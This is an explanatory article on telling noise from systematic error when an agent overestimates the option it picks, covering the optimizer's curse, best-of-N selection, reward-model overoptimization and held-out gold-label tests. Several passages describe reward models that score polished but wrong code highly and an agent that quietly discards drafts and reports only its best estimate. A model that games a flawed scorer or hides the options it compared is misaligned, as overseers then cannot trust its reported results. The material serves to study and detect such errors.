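# Diagnosing whether an agent's overestimation comes from noise or systematic error

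## What can make an agent overestimate the option it chooses?

An agent that has to choose among several options (plans, answers, designs, actions) usually estimates the value of each and takes the one with the highest estimate. On average, that option turns out worse than estimated. The agent's overestimate is the chosen option's estimated value minus its true value, averaged over many decisions. Decision analysts, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have all described this effect. It can come from noise, which is error that changes when someone repeats the estimate with fresh data or a fresh run, or from systematic error, which recurs when someone repeats the estimate in the same way. The two need different fixes, and the size of the overestimate does not show which is causing it.

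*Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent of this kind. It is a coding agent that rewrites a scaffold, the software around a language model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The agent writes one version after another, runs each on the same set of tasks, and returns the version with the highest score. Suppose it writes three versions, which pass 20, 21 and 25 of 40 tasks. It returns the third, which has an apparent pass rate of 62.5 percent but passes 54 percent of the next thousand tasks.

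The third version may have done well on those forty tasks by chance. The automatic grader may pass almost any answer in a certain format, and the third version happens to produce that format. Or the forty tasks may have been easier than the later ones, in which case all three scores were too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Random error alone can make an agent overestimate the option it chooses. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it can arise even when each individual estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest case, there are three options, each with a true value of exactly zero. Their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation one. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, which is above zero unless all three estimates are below zero. Seven times in eight, therefore, the agent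 expects a gain from an option that is worth nothing. On average, it overestimates the chosen option by 0.85.

Whatever the units, the average disappointment with three equally good options is 85 percent of the standard deviation of the estimates, and it grows with the number of options. For a pass rate near one half, measured on forty tasks, the standard deviation is about eight percentage points. The best-scoring of three equally good scaffolds would therefore look roughly seven points too good on average, provided the errors in their scores are independent. The drop in the example was 8.5 points.

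Smith and Winkler use "true value" to mean the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The actual outcome is a single draw around that value. Outcomes that persistently fall short of estimates over many decisions are evidence of overestimation, but one bad outcome is not, because even a good plan can end badly.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that an agent that chooses the option with the highest estimate will not underestimate it on average, provided the estimates are unbiased. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is at most as high. The gap between estimate and true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one. Which option is best does not depend on the estimates, so if these are unbiased, the best option's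 gap averages zero. The chosen option's gap must then average zero or more. The proof does not require normal distributions, independent errors or equally noisy estimates.

Options of equal worth are the worst case. If the true values lie apart, at −Δ, 0 and Δ, the agent picks the best option more often and the disappointment shrinks, though more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. Its simulation contained an error, and Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) raised the figures considerably. With neighbouring options one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and not 0.22, even though the agent now makes the right choice 73 percent of the time. At two standard deviations it is still 0.21. (Ben-Haim's notes reproduce the old numbers.)

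The idea behind the optimizer's curse is older than its name. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* builds on Harrison and March's *Decision making and postdecision surprises* (1984), from which it takes the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between a decision's actual and estimated value. It also cites earlier work, including a 1974 note by Brown on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital investments and work by Capen, Clapp and Campbell (1971) on competitive bidding. A closely related effect in bidding is the winner's curse, in which the contractor who wins with the lowest bid has quite possibly won by underestimating the cost. People do not seem to allow for these effects when they choose. In four studies with students and managers, *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* found behaviour consistent with naivety about the link between misjudging an option and choosing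 it. On that account, the inflated expectation exists before the choice, which distinguishes it from motivated reasoning.

The curse does not necessarily lead to worse choices. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the decisions may be perfectly good and that the fault lies in the forecast of their results. This is plainly right in the three-option case, where no choice could have done better, but not when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box is correctly labeled 50. The other nine labels have large random errors, and the highest of them is 60. An agent that goes by the labels takes the box marked 60, but all nine of the noisy boxes hold 45 coins, so it ends up with five fewer than if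 it had taken the box marked 50.

### What an estimate consists of

In all these cases the error is noise. To cover the grader with a taste for one format, or the tasks that were too easy, the description of error has to be finer. Metrology, the science of measurement, supplies half of it. The international vocabulary that OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, distributes defines error as the measured value minus a reference value. Systematic error is the component that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats the measurement; random error is the component that varies unpredictably. A metrologist usually has one object on the bench. An agent that chooses has several, and so it also matters whether an error is the same for all of them. With both distinctions in place, the estimate of option i is

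estimate_i = true value_i + b + c + a_i + e_i

Consider a teacher who has to pick the best essay from a pile.

The constant offset, b, is systematic error of the same size for every option. The teacher gives every essay five points too many, this year and next. Practice tasks that are easier than the real work create the same kind of error for a coding agent, at least if they raise every version's score equally.

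The shared error, c, also affects all options equally, but it varies from one decision to the next. The teacher is in a good mood on the afternoon she marks this pile, and every mark goes up by three. On another afternoon she might have taken three off. Smith and Winkler give examples from business: all the plans for developing an oil field may rest on one estimate of the oil in place, and all the strategies for a research project on one probability of technical success. c covers only the part of such an error that changes every plan's estimated value by the same amount. If overestimating the oil raises the estimate most for the plan with the most wells, the extra error is specific to that plan.

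The option-specific systematic error, a_i, differs between options and recurs each time the same option is evaluated. For example, a teacher who likes neat handwriting gives a neat essay a bonus every time she marks it, but never gives one to an untidy essay. A grader that rewards a format makes the same kind of error.

The remaining error is option-specific noise, e_i. For example, the teacher's attention slips and she overlooks a mistake in one essay. On a second reading she would probably catch it, and perhaps overlook something in a different essay. *How noisy is your company*, from strategy+business, describes a more serious case, in which a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

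To keep the terms from overlapping, let a_i average zero over the options the agent meets, c over decisions, and e_i over repetitions. Any remaining average error is b, which can be negative.

Whether an error repeats depends on what one repeats. The book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein that strategy+business reviews separates "occasion noise", which is the radiologist's, from "level noise" (some judges are harsher than others overall) and "pattern noise" (different people react differently to particular cases). Across a court system with many judges, all three are noise. But for a defendant whose case always comes before the same judge, that judge's severity is a constant offset, and the judge's reaction to this particular sort of case is an a_i. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard guide to measurement uncertainty, similarly notes that a random component in one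 measurement can become a systematic one in another measurement that uses the first result as an input.

Chen and colleagues write their agent's score as true utility plus an error term, which combines the luck of which tasks are in the set with the luck of each run. Rerunning a version on the same forty tasks resamples the luck of the run, but only new tasks would resample the luck of the tasks. A learned scoring model has a similar problem. Its training labels may have been noisy, but after training that noise is fixed in the model's weights, so the same answer gets the same wrong score every time. Anyone who calls an error noise should therefore be able to say what would have to be repeated to resample it.

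### Repeating and differing

Whether an error recurs and whether it differs between options are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. A systematic error can raise some estimates more than others, and noise can shift all of them together.

| | Same for every option | Differs between options |
|---|---|---|
| **Recurs when the estimate is made again** | Constant offset b: the ranking stays as it was | Option-specific systematic error a_i: choosing favours options with upward error |
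| **Redrawn when the estimate is made again** | Shared error c: the ranking stays as it was | Option-specific noise e_i: choosing favours options with upward error |

Adding the same number to every estimate cannot change which one is highest, so b and c do not affect the choice. The offset b adds its full value to the overestimate in every decision. The shared error c makes individual decisions look better or worse than they are, but it averages out over many decisions. Smith and Winkler show this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the two errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time. The agent picks a high estimate whenever there is one, so the chosen estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the two errors are always the same, both estimates are too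 high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overestimate is zero.

The average overestimate for chosen options is therefore b plus the averages of a_i and e_i over those options. Both errors average zero over all options, but not over chosen ones, because a large positive error of either kind makes an option more likely to be chosen.

In the three-option case, systematic error can produce the same overestimate as noise. Suppose the true values are still zero, but each option's error is a fixed quirk of the estimator, and these errors vary across options with a standard deviation of one. Over many such trios, the winner's estimate again averages 0.85. An observer who sees each estimate only once cannot tell this agent from Smith and Winkler's. The difference appears only when someone estimates the winner again. The new estimates average zero if the error was noise, but still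 average 0.85 if it was a quirk of the estimator. If each source contributes half the variance, they average about 0.42.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards how much each action is worth, first attributed overestimation to particular sources of error. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) blamed functions too inflexible to fit the true values, and van Hasselt (2010) blamed noise in the environment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) then argued that inaccurate estimates are enough to cause overestimation, whatever made them inaccurate. They proved this for the case in which all m actions have the same true value. If the errors sum to zero over the actions and their mean square is C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For three actions and C = 1, that is 0.71. The theorem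 does not involve probability, and the errors may depend on one another in any way.

Their demonstration contains no randomness either. In every state, all ten actions have the same true value. For each action, the researchers fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at a few sampled states, using a slightly different set of states each time. The fitted curves are therefore wrong in different places, and at almost every state the highest of the ten estimates is above the true value. Repeating the procedure would reproduce every curve, so this is a clear case of a_i, and an agent that takes the maximum still overestimates.

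According to the same paper, a uniform overestimate would not change the agent's preferences, but in practice the errors differ between states and actions. Two qualifications apply to b and c more generally. First, an offset leaves the choice unchanged only if it applies to every option. If one option is to do nothing and its value is known exactly, an offset of five points on all the others will make the agent act too often. Second, when an agent builds new estimates from old ones, as in reinforcement learning, inflated values can spread unevenly from one state to the next.

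### Why the source matters

The usual remedies for noise do little about error that repeats. According to JCGM's guide to measurement, more observations usually reduce random error, but a systematic effect needs a correction once someone has recognised it. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Daniel Kahneman said that averaging twelve underwriters' assessments of the same risk removes the noise but not the bias. Averaging would in fact only shrink the noise, by a factor of about three and a half if it is independent. *BAGEN* (2026) found that language-model agents are optimistic when they forecast how much of their budget a task will still consume, and that averaging over more turns does not remove this optimism.

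Shrinkage has the same limit. It pulls estimates toward a prior or a group mean, and pulls noisier estimates harder. It works well in the coin example because the size of the random error is printed on each box. Without such a label, an agent has to gauge the noise from how much its estimates scatter when it repeats them. The teacher's fondness for neat handwriting produces no scatter, so shrinkage based on repeated marking would treat the neat essay's bonus as real quality unless someone who knew about the habit supplied its size. A second estimator helps only as far as its errors differ from those of the first. Van Hasselt and colleagues' Double DQN uses one network to choose an action and another to evaluate it, but the evaluating network is an older copy of the choosing one, and according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), the method only partly reduces the bias.

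A wrong diagnosis can therefore waste a team's effort. If the team mistakes a_i for noise, it will keep rerunning the same test and grow more certain of the wrong answer. It may also rebuild a grader that was fine if it mistakes noise for a flaw in the grader.

Diagnosing overestimation requires something to compare the estimates with. OIML's vocabulary describes the true value as unknowable in practice, so a gold label has to stand in for it. A gold label is the best available measurement of the true value, and it must have played no part in making the estimate or the choice. For the scaffold agent, this could be an engineer's careful check of whether each task was really solved. Held-out data are cases set aside before the estimating and choosing begin. Gold labels and held-out data address different sources of error. Chen and colleagues estimate true utility on held-out tasks, which deals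 with the possibility that the original tasks happened to favor the chosen option, but each of their benchmarks applies the same grader to both sets. If a grader overrated some format, it would do the same on the held-out tasks. Gold labels would expose that bias, but gold labels on the original forty tasks alone would not show whether those tasks happened to favor the chosen option.

Since choosing exploits a_i and e_i alike, no single comparison can be expected to settle where an overestimate comes from. Four tests approach the question from different sides:

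- **Number of options.** The agent chooses from larger and larger sets of options, and the analyst records whether the overestimate grows.
- **Gold-labelled held-out data.** The analyst measures the chosen options with gold labels on cases that played no part in the choice, and compares the result with the estimates.
- **Correlation of errors.** The analyst repeats the estimates, or brings in a different estimator, and looks at whether the same options come out too high again.
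- **Change of distribution.** The agent moves to cases of a different kind, and the analyst looks at whether the overestimate changes with them.

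## Does the overestimate grow with the number of options compared?

If an agent considers only one option, the optimizer's curse cannot inflate its estimate, because there is nothing to choose between. Each additional option increases the chance that the highest estimate contains a large upward error. A constant offset b adds the same amount however many options the agent compares. Varying the number of options should therefore separate the offset from the overestimation caused by choosing the highest estimate.

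### Running the test

The analyst uses the same estimator and pool of options throughout. Every option needs a value estimate and a gold label. The analyst draws random subsets of K options, picks the option with the highest estimate in each subset, subtracts its gold label from its estimate, and averages the differences. Repeating this for K = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on gives the overestimate as a function of K.

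Random subsets of one pool of options make a better comparison than past decisions that happened to involve few or many options, because the subsets differ only in size. Past decisions may differ in difficulty, since an agent may generate more options when a problem is hard. The agent may also build later options on earlier ones, as the scaffold agent of Chen and colleagues does, so the tenth version is not the same kind of option as the first.

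Counting gives each option's exact probability of winning, so there is no need to draw the subsets. In a pool of 64, the option with the highest estimate belongs to a quarter of all subsets of 16 and wins every one of them. The top four options together win 69 percent, so the right-hand end of the curve depends on very few gold labels. Drawing more subsets from the same pool would not help with this, but using pools from many different decisions would, and it would also average out the shared error c.

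### The expected curve

Suppose the true values of the options are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. The errors a_i and e_i are also normal, independent of the true values and of each other, and their variances add to t². The estimates then have mean μ + b and standard deviation √(s² + t²). Let k_K be the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0 for one draw, about 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. On average, the highest of K estimates is √(s² + t²) × k_K above μ + b.

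Part of that lead is real and part of it is error. With independent normal terms the split follows the variances: error accounts, on average, for the fraction t²/(s² + t²) of an estimate's distance from the mean. Multiplying the lead by this fraction and adding the offset gives

overestimate = b + t²/√(s² + t²) × k_K

The rest of the lead is a real gain, so the chosen option's true value averages μ + s²/√(s² + t²) × k_K.

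The overestimate grows linearly with k_K, but it grows more and more slowly with K itself. Going from one option to four adds 1.03 to k_K, from four to sixteen adds 0.74, and from sixteen to sixty-four adds 0.58. If all the options are equally good, s is zero and the slope against k_K is t, so the overestimate for three options with t = 1 is the familiar 0.85. The slope falls as the true values move apart, in line with the corrected figures of Smith and Winkler. With t = 8, for example, it is 8 when s = 0, 6.4 when s = 6 and 3.8 when s = 15. A steeper line can therefore come from more similar options as well as from larger errors.

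Two hypothetical coding agents illustrate the contrast this test is meant to detect. Each compares versions whose true pass rates have a standard deviation of six percentage points. The first agent uses practice tasks so easy that they raise every version's pass rate by ten points, and its scores have no other error. The second uses forty tasks of the right difficulty, and its scores have random errors with a standard deviation of eight points.

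| Options compared, K | k_K | Overestimate with only an offset | Overestimate with only noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 points | 0 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 10 points | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 9.8 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 10 points | 11.3 points |

Both agents overestimate by about ten points when choosing among ten options, but they differ when the number of options, K, varies. The offset produces the same overestimate at every K, while the overestimate from noise starts at zero and grows with K. An agent with both problems would overestimate by ten points at first, and by more as K grows.

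The intercept is the more trustworthy part of the result. At K = 1 the "chosen" option is a random member of the pool, and both a_i and e_i average zero over random options, so the average overestimate is b whatever the shape of the distributions. This requires the estimate and the gold label to be in the same unit, such as pass rates, probabilities or money. Many learned scoring models have an arbitrary zero point, so an offset in their raw scores is meaningless.

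### What the slope leaves open

A third agent has tasks of the right difficulty, and enough of them that luck hardly matters. Its grader overrates programs written in some formats and underrates programs written in others, and these errors also have a standard deviation of eight points. Running the grader again gives the same scores. This agent's line is identical to the noisy agent's, at 0, 6.6, 9.8 and 11.3 points.

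The main limit of the test is that its formula depends only on the sum t², not on how much a_i and e_i each contribute. Drawing subsets regroups the same options, and each option keeps the same error. An upward slope therefore shows that the errors differ between options and that the agent tends to choose overestimated ones. As with the three worthless options, only new estimates can show whether the errors recur.

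A downward slope is more informative because it must come from systematic error. Noise that averages zero for every option cannot push the overestimate below the intercept, b. Ben-Haim's proof covers noise around any fixed set of values, including values already distorted by a_i. A teacher who pulls every mark toward the middle, for example, would produce a downward slope, because the best essay in a large pile would get a mark well below its worth.

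### Options that nobody counted

The test assumes that the agent has not already chosen among options before the test begins. An agent built on a language model can easily violate this assumption. It may compare several plans in its reasoning, then present only one with a value estimate. The analyst then records K = 1, although the agent compared several options.

Suppose the noisy agent from the table writes four drafts each time and submits only the one with the highest estimate, along with that estimate. A single submission is then overestimated by 6.6 points, where the analyst expects zero. The best of four submissions is really the best of sixteen drafts, with an overestimate of 11.3 points, and the best of sixteen submissions is the best of sixty-four drafts, with an overestimate of 15 points. Plotted against the nominal k_K, these overestimates lie close to a straight line with an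 intercept of 6.6 and a slope of about 4.8. The analyst would mistake the intercept for a systematic offset and would also underestimate the agent's noise.

How much of the hidden choice carries over into the reported estimate depends on how the agent makes that choice. If the agent discards drafts on a first impression and then estimates the remaining one afresh, the noise in the first impression does not carry over, but a preference that affects both the impression and the later estimate does. Hidden options can therefore inflate the intercept through a_i even when the agent re-estimates the draft it picked.

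The best precaution is for someone other than the agent to supply the options and ask for a separate estimate of each. Reading the agent's reasoning can help count the plans it discarded, but only if the reasoning is complete. Human planners hide options too, and may have dropped a dozen other infrastructure projects by the time one reaches a minister.

### When a larger choice gives a worse result

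A growing overestimate is not in itself a reason to compare fewer options. In the example with s = 6 and t = 8, the best-scoring of sixteen versions looks 17.7 points better than an average version and is really 6.4 points better. The choice is good despite the poor forecast, and under the formula's assumptions it keeps improving as K grows. In experiments with language models, comparing more options has not always improved the choice.

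A common method is best-of-N, in which a language model generates N answers to a prompt, a second model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The scorer is often a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true value of the chosen answer changes as N grows. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with six billion parameters and treated its scores as the true values. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth of these for checking, and trained smaller reward models on the rest.

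When the smaller models chose among more and more answers, the gold score of the chosen answer first rose and later fell. The researchers described the curve by

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of log N − (N − 1)/N, a measure of how far choosing shifts the output away from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β are constants for each reward model. They arrived at this formula with data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it in an experiment that went up to N = 60,000.

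Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues derived the same division between real lead and error as above, and noted that if such errors were the only problem, the gold score would have to rise along with the predicted score. Either the errors had a different distribution or something else caused the fall, and their data did not show which.

They shifted each reward model's scores so that the average answer scored zero, which would have removed any constant offset from their curves. The growing gap between predicted and gold scores did not come from scoring noise either, because a trained reward model's errors are of type a_i.

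Some of this fixed error came from chance in which comparisons were sampled for training. Training on the same comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, while training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this dependence in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached at any N up to 8,192. This peak rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Such growth is slow, since the square root of the logarithm rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this five-hundredfold increase in data.

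The same pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to the labels that a third contradicted the gold model. They drew the noisy labels once and kept them throughout training, so the noise became part of each reward model's systematic error.

### Which errors make the true value fall

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out when best-of-N can start to do harm. They begin by ranking all the answers that a model might give to a prompt by their scores. Let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average true value of the answers at that position. The best-scoring of N answers lies at or below position u only if all N of them do, which has probability u^N. Its position therefore has density N u^(N−1), and its average true value is

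V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

Every position in the ranking counts equally at N = 1, but at N = 64 the winner comes from the top one percent almost half the time. The scorer's behaviour in that one percent then matters about as much as its behaviour everywhere else, yet it has little effect on measures of average accuracy.

A sixty-fifth answer changes the result only if it outscores the best of the first sixty-four, and the change is the difference in Q between their positions. So the true value can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that answers with higher scores are worse on average than answers with somewhat lower ones. Gui and colleagues also prove that V cannot have more turning points than Q.

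Which option is chosen depends only on how the estimates rank, so the true value of the chosen option doesn't depend on b. Instead, b has to be estimated from the intercept of the overestimate.

Whether Q falls at the top depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half the answers are right, with true value 1, and half are wrong, with true value 0. The score is the true value plus an independent error. To reach the same high score, a wrong answer needs an error one unit larger than a right answer does. The chance that a high-scoring answer is right therefore depends on how much rarer the larger error is. The following table gives that chance for three error distributions with scale 1.

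| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, each extra unit of error cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last. An extremely high score is therefore strong evidence of a right answer, and the true value of the chosen answer approaches the best possible as more answers are compared. With Laplace errors, each extra unit cuts the probability by the same factor, so beyond a certain point a higher score adds no evidence, and the true value levels off. Student-t errors have a heavy tail, so an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, and a score of 100 is hardly evidence of a right answer. The true value rises at first, then falls back to that of a random pick. For the errors in the last column, it is highest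 when eleven answers are compared.

Gui and colleagues tested these predictions in simulations with up to 512 options. As options were added, the true value of the selected option never fell with normal errors, but it always eventually fell with Student-t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, even when scores and true values correlated strongly. For the heaviest tail (2.5 degrees of freedom), making the estimator more accurate by raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 options to 32 and reduced the subsequent fall from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the true value.

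So far we have assumed that errors are equally large for good and bad options. If they are larger for bad options, even normally distributed errors can do damage. Imagine a teacher whose marks are reliable for good essays but vary wildly in both directions for bad ones. Her marks are right on average for essays of every quality, but in a large enough pile the highest mark will go to a bad essay, because only bad essays get marks that far above their true quality. *Whether or Where?* proves that as the number of options grows, the true value of the chosen option approaches the value at which the error variance is largest. If that value is below average, the agent ends up doing worse than if it had picked at random.

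In one simulation of this kind, the chosen option's true value dropped by 1.94 standard deviations between its peak and 512 options. The best possible option was only 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so the option chosen from 512 had to be below average. In another simulation, the scorer put 83 percent of pairs in the right order, but the chosen option's true value still fell by 0.6 standard deviations after peaking at 32 options.

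### Real answers and real reward models

Theory allows a fall under many conditions. To see how often one occurs, Gui and colleagues used a public collection of 32 answers per prompt, generated by four models from 2024. They paired thirteen reward models with five kinds of task, for 65 cases. For each case they computed the tail excess, which is the share of right answers among the four highest-scoring minus the share among all 32. A negative tail excess means that the highest-scoring answers are right less often than the full set.

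Six of the 65 figures were negative, all on the same task, writing short Python programs. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two programs and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, accuracy fell as soon as there was more than one program to choose from, and picking the best-scoring of 32 was between 7.6 and 17.1 points worse than picking one at random.

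The wrong programs at the top of the ranking were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and include a description of it. This fits a systematic preference for professional-looking code, but these correlations do not prove that the appearance caused the high scores. The tail excess also depended on which model wrote the programs. For the reward model Eurus, it was +13 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −13 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, so no number of options was safe for Eurus in general.

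An analyst can look for the cause of a fall in accuracy by changing the form of the reward model's input, as a separate experiment did. The researchers generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and gave the same answers to reward models in different forms. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model received both question and answer, accuracy showed no clear fall as more answers were compared. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at four answers and was six points lower at 256. The clear fall disappeared when the researchers kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted. The fall may therefore have been at least partly due to the altered format of the answer-only test, in which the answer appeared as if the user had written it.

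### Capping the number of options

A team that finds a fall can compare fewer options. Gui and colleagues tested a rule for this on the 65 cases. They split the prompts into two halves. If the tail excess was negative in one half, they capped the number of answers in the other half at the number that had worked best in the first. Otherwise they kept all 32 answers. They used separate halves because choosing a cap is itself a choice among options, so results on the prompts used to choose it would overstate how well it works.

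In the six cases with a negative tail excess, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the half not used to set it. Over all 65 cases the gain was 0.85 points, because the cap usually changed nothing. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs the reward model orders correctly, identified the problem cases almost as well as the tail excess did. It was between 39 and 54 percent in the six bad cases, so these reward models ranked programs at about chance level or worse. No case in this collection resembled the simulated scorer that was accurate on average but unreliable among its top-ranked answers. A softer rule, which picks at random but favours high-ranking answers, gained almost as much as the cap.

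Capping the number of answers compared limits how much selection takes place, so it helps whether the errors in the top-scoring answers are noise or systematic. For the three reward models that made results worse as soon as they were used to choose between answers, the best cap was one answer, which means not using the reward model.

### Why a rising curve is no guarantee

Accuracy that is still climbing at 32 answers may fall before 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no test up to a given N can rule out a later fall. For any curve measured up to N, another curve matches it as closely as one likes over that range and then drops back to the level of a random pick.

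Rare, large errors can make the overestimate grow with the number of options, even when tests on small sets show no growth. Suppose a fault adds 50 points to the estimated pass rate of one program in 10,000. A set of sixteen programs contains such a program only 0.16 percent of the time, so the fault adds less than a tenth of a point to the average overestimate. Among sets of 10,000 programs, 63 percent contain at least one, and the fault adds around 30 points. If the agent were otherwise perfect, a plot of its overestimate against the number of options would look flat in any practical test. The warning therefore applies to the overestimate as much as to the true value, and a flat line is evidence about an agent only at the set sizes tested.

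The simulations include a milder example, in which the errors follow a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom. This distribution is close to normal but has a heavy tail, so the selected option's true value must eventually fall as more options are compared, although it was still rising at 512 options.

### Right and wrong answers in competition

*Whether or Where?* starts from the distribution of errors, while *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) starts from the scores of correct and wrong answers. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers, the means determine which group has the higher maximum when there are few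 answers. The standard deviations determine it when there are many, because the maximum of a more widely spread group grows faster as answers are added.

Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread. Three other patterns are possible. Accuracy can rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall first and recover later. When it rises and then falls, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

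N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This is an approximation to the turning point and ignores, among other things, how common right answers are.

Both papers predict the same decline when wrong answers scatter more widely than right ones. *Whether or Where?* finds that the choice improves without limit under normal errors because it assumes that right and wrong answers scatter equally.

Yano and colleagues examined 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model, each with 10,000 answers, using six reward models. Right answers had the higher average score in every setting they summarised, and wrong answers usually had the larger variance, perhaps because there are many ways of being wrong, from gibberish to a near miss. For one small reward model, Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B, on school-level arithmetic problems, right answers had an average score of 4.2 and a variance of 1.9, while wrong answers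 had an average of 1.1 and a variance of 5.3. If these averages described a single problem, the formula would give a crossover at about 280 answers. For another reward model, RAMO, it would be about 20.

On 71 percent of the individual problems, right answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the larger spread. If scores are normally distributed even in the tails, accuracy on these problems should eventually decline as more answers are compared, though that may take thousands of answers. The six cases in 65 measure something different, because they are averages over many prompts with at most 32 answers. The assumption of normal scores is also doubtful. For RAMO's scores of right answers in one set of mathematics problems, a normal distribution passed a standard test of fit only 47 percent of the time, while a skewed, heavier-tailed distribution passed 81 percent of the time.

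An average over all problems can also hide a decline on some of them. Overall, the small Skywork model's accuracy rose from 32.6 percent when it chose among 32 answers to 37.3 percent when it chose among 8,192. On the problems where accuracy declined, it fell from 15.8 to 3.7 percent. An analyst who plots only the overall curve would miss this decline, so the option-count test is worth repeating for separate groups of cases.

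Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't need gold labels, which are often unavailable when choosing an answer. The rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops generating once the estimated N* has passed. On the declining problems, it raised the small Skywork model's final accuracy from 3.7 to 7.9 percent, which is still only half the accuracy at 32 answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the rule generated 28 percent fewer answers.

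The rule assumes that right answers score higher on average, which was false in 11 percent of cases. It therefore assumes that the scorer is broadly sound, which a diagnosis would have to establish. Gui and colleagues found that a simpler label-free measure, the spread of the highest scores, predicted the benefit of a cap worse than chance. The shape of the scores alone does not determine whether the top-scoring answers are right or wrong.

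### Tracing a fall to its source

If the true value of the chosen option falls as N grows, independent normal errors of equal spread cannot fully explain the drop. The errors may have a heavy tail or vary more among bad options, or high scores may go with low quality in some other way. Any of these can happen with either noise or systematic error.

Suppose two graders score programs. One has an intermittent fault that gives a huge bonus to a random one in every thousand programs. The other gives the same bonus to any program that contains a certain comment, which appears in one in a thousand programs regardless of quality. For both graders, accuracy rises and then starts to fall at the same N. Rerunning the first grader would almost certainly remove the winner's bonus, whereas the second would award it again. The reward models' errors were systematic, but a panel of erratic human judges could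 have produced the same curves.

The point at which the fall begins can help distinguish noise from systematic error. If noise is independent between options and symmetric around zero, the better of two options has at least an even chance of getting the higher score. Choosing the higher-scoring option then cannot be worse, on average, than picking at random. But the Python scores from Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B made the choice worse from the second option onward. An analyst could have concluded from this, without knowing how the scores were produced, that the scorer had a systematic error or that its noise was strongly lopsided.

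If the true value of the chosen option keeps rising as more options are compared, that is only weak evidence in the agent's favour. With sixteen options, the invented agent with noisy scores and the one with a biased grader both choose versions 6.4 points better than average and overestimate them by 11.3 points.

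## Does the overestimate persist on gold-labelled held-out data?

Varying the number of options requires an estimate and a gold label for every option in a large pool. A test that needs less data measures only the two ends of that curve. The analyst compares estimates with gold labels for randomly picked options and for options the agent picked, using cases that were not used to make the estimates or the choice.

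### Random options and chosen options

Picking options at random is the K = 1 case, so the average gap between estimate and gold label is the constant offset b. For the options the agent chose, the average gap is the total overestimate. Subtracting b from this total gives the part due to selection.

The table below applies this to the three invented coding agents, each choosing among sixteen versions. It shows how far a score exceeds the gold label, in percentage points. For the last column, the original grader rescores the chosen version on new practice tasks.

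| Source of error | Random versions | Chosen versions | Chosen versions, new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks are too easy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Scores are noisy | 0 | 11.3 | 0 |
| Grader favours some formats | 0 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

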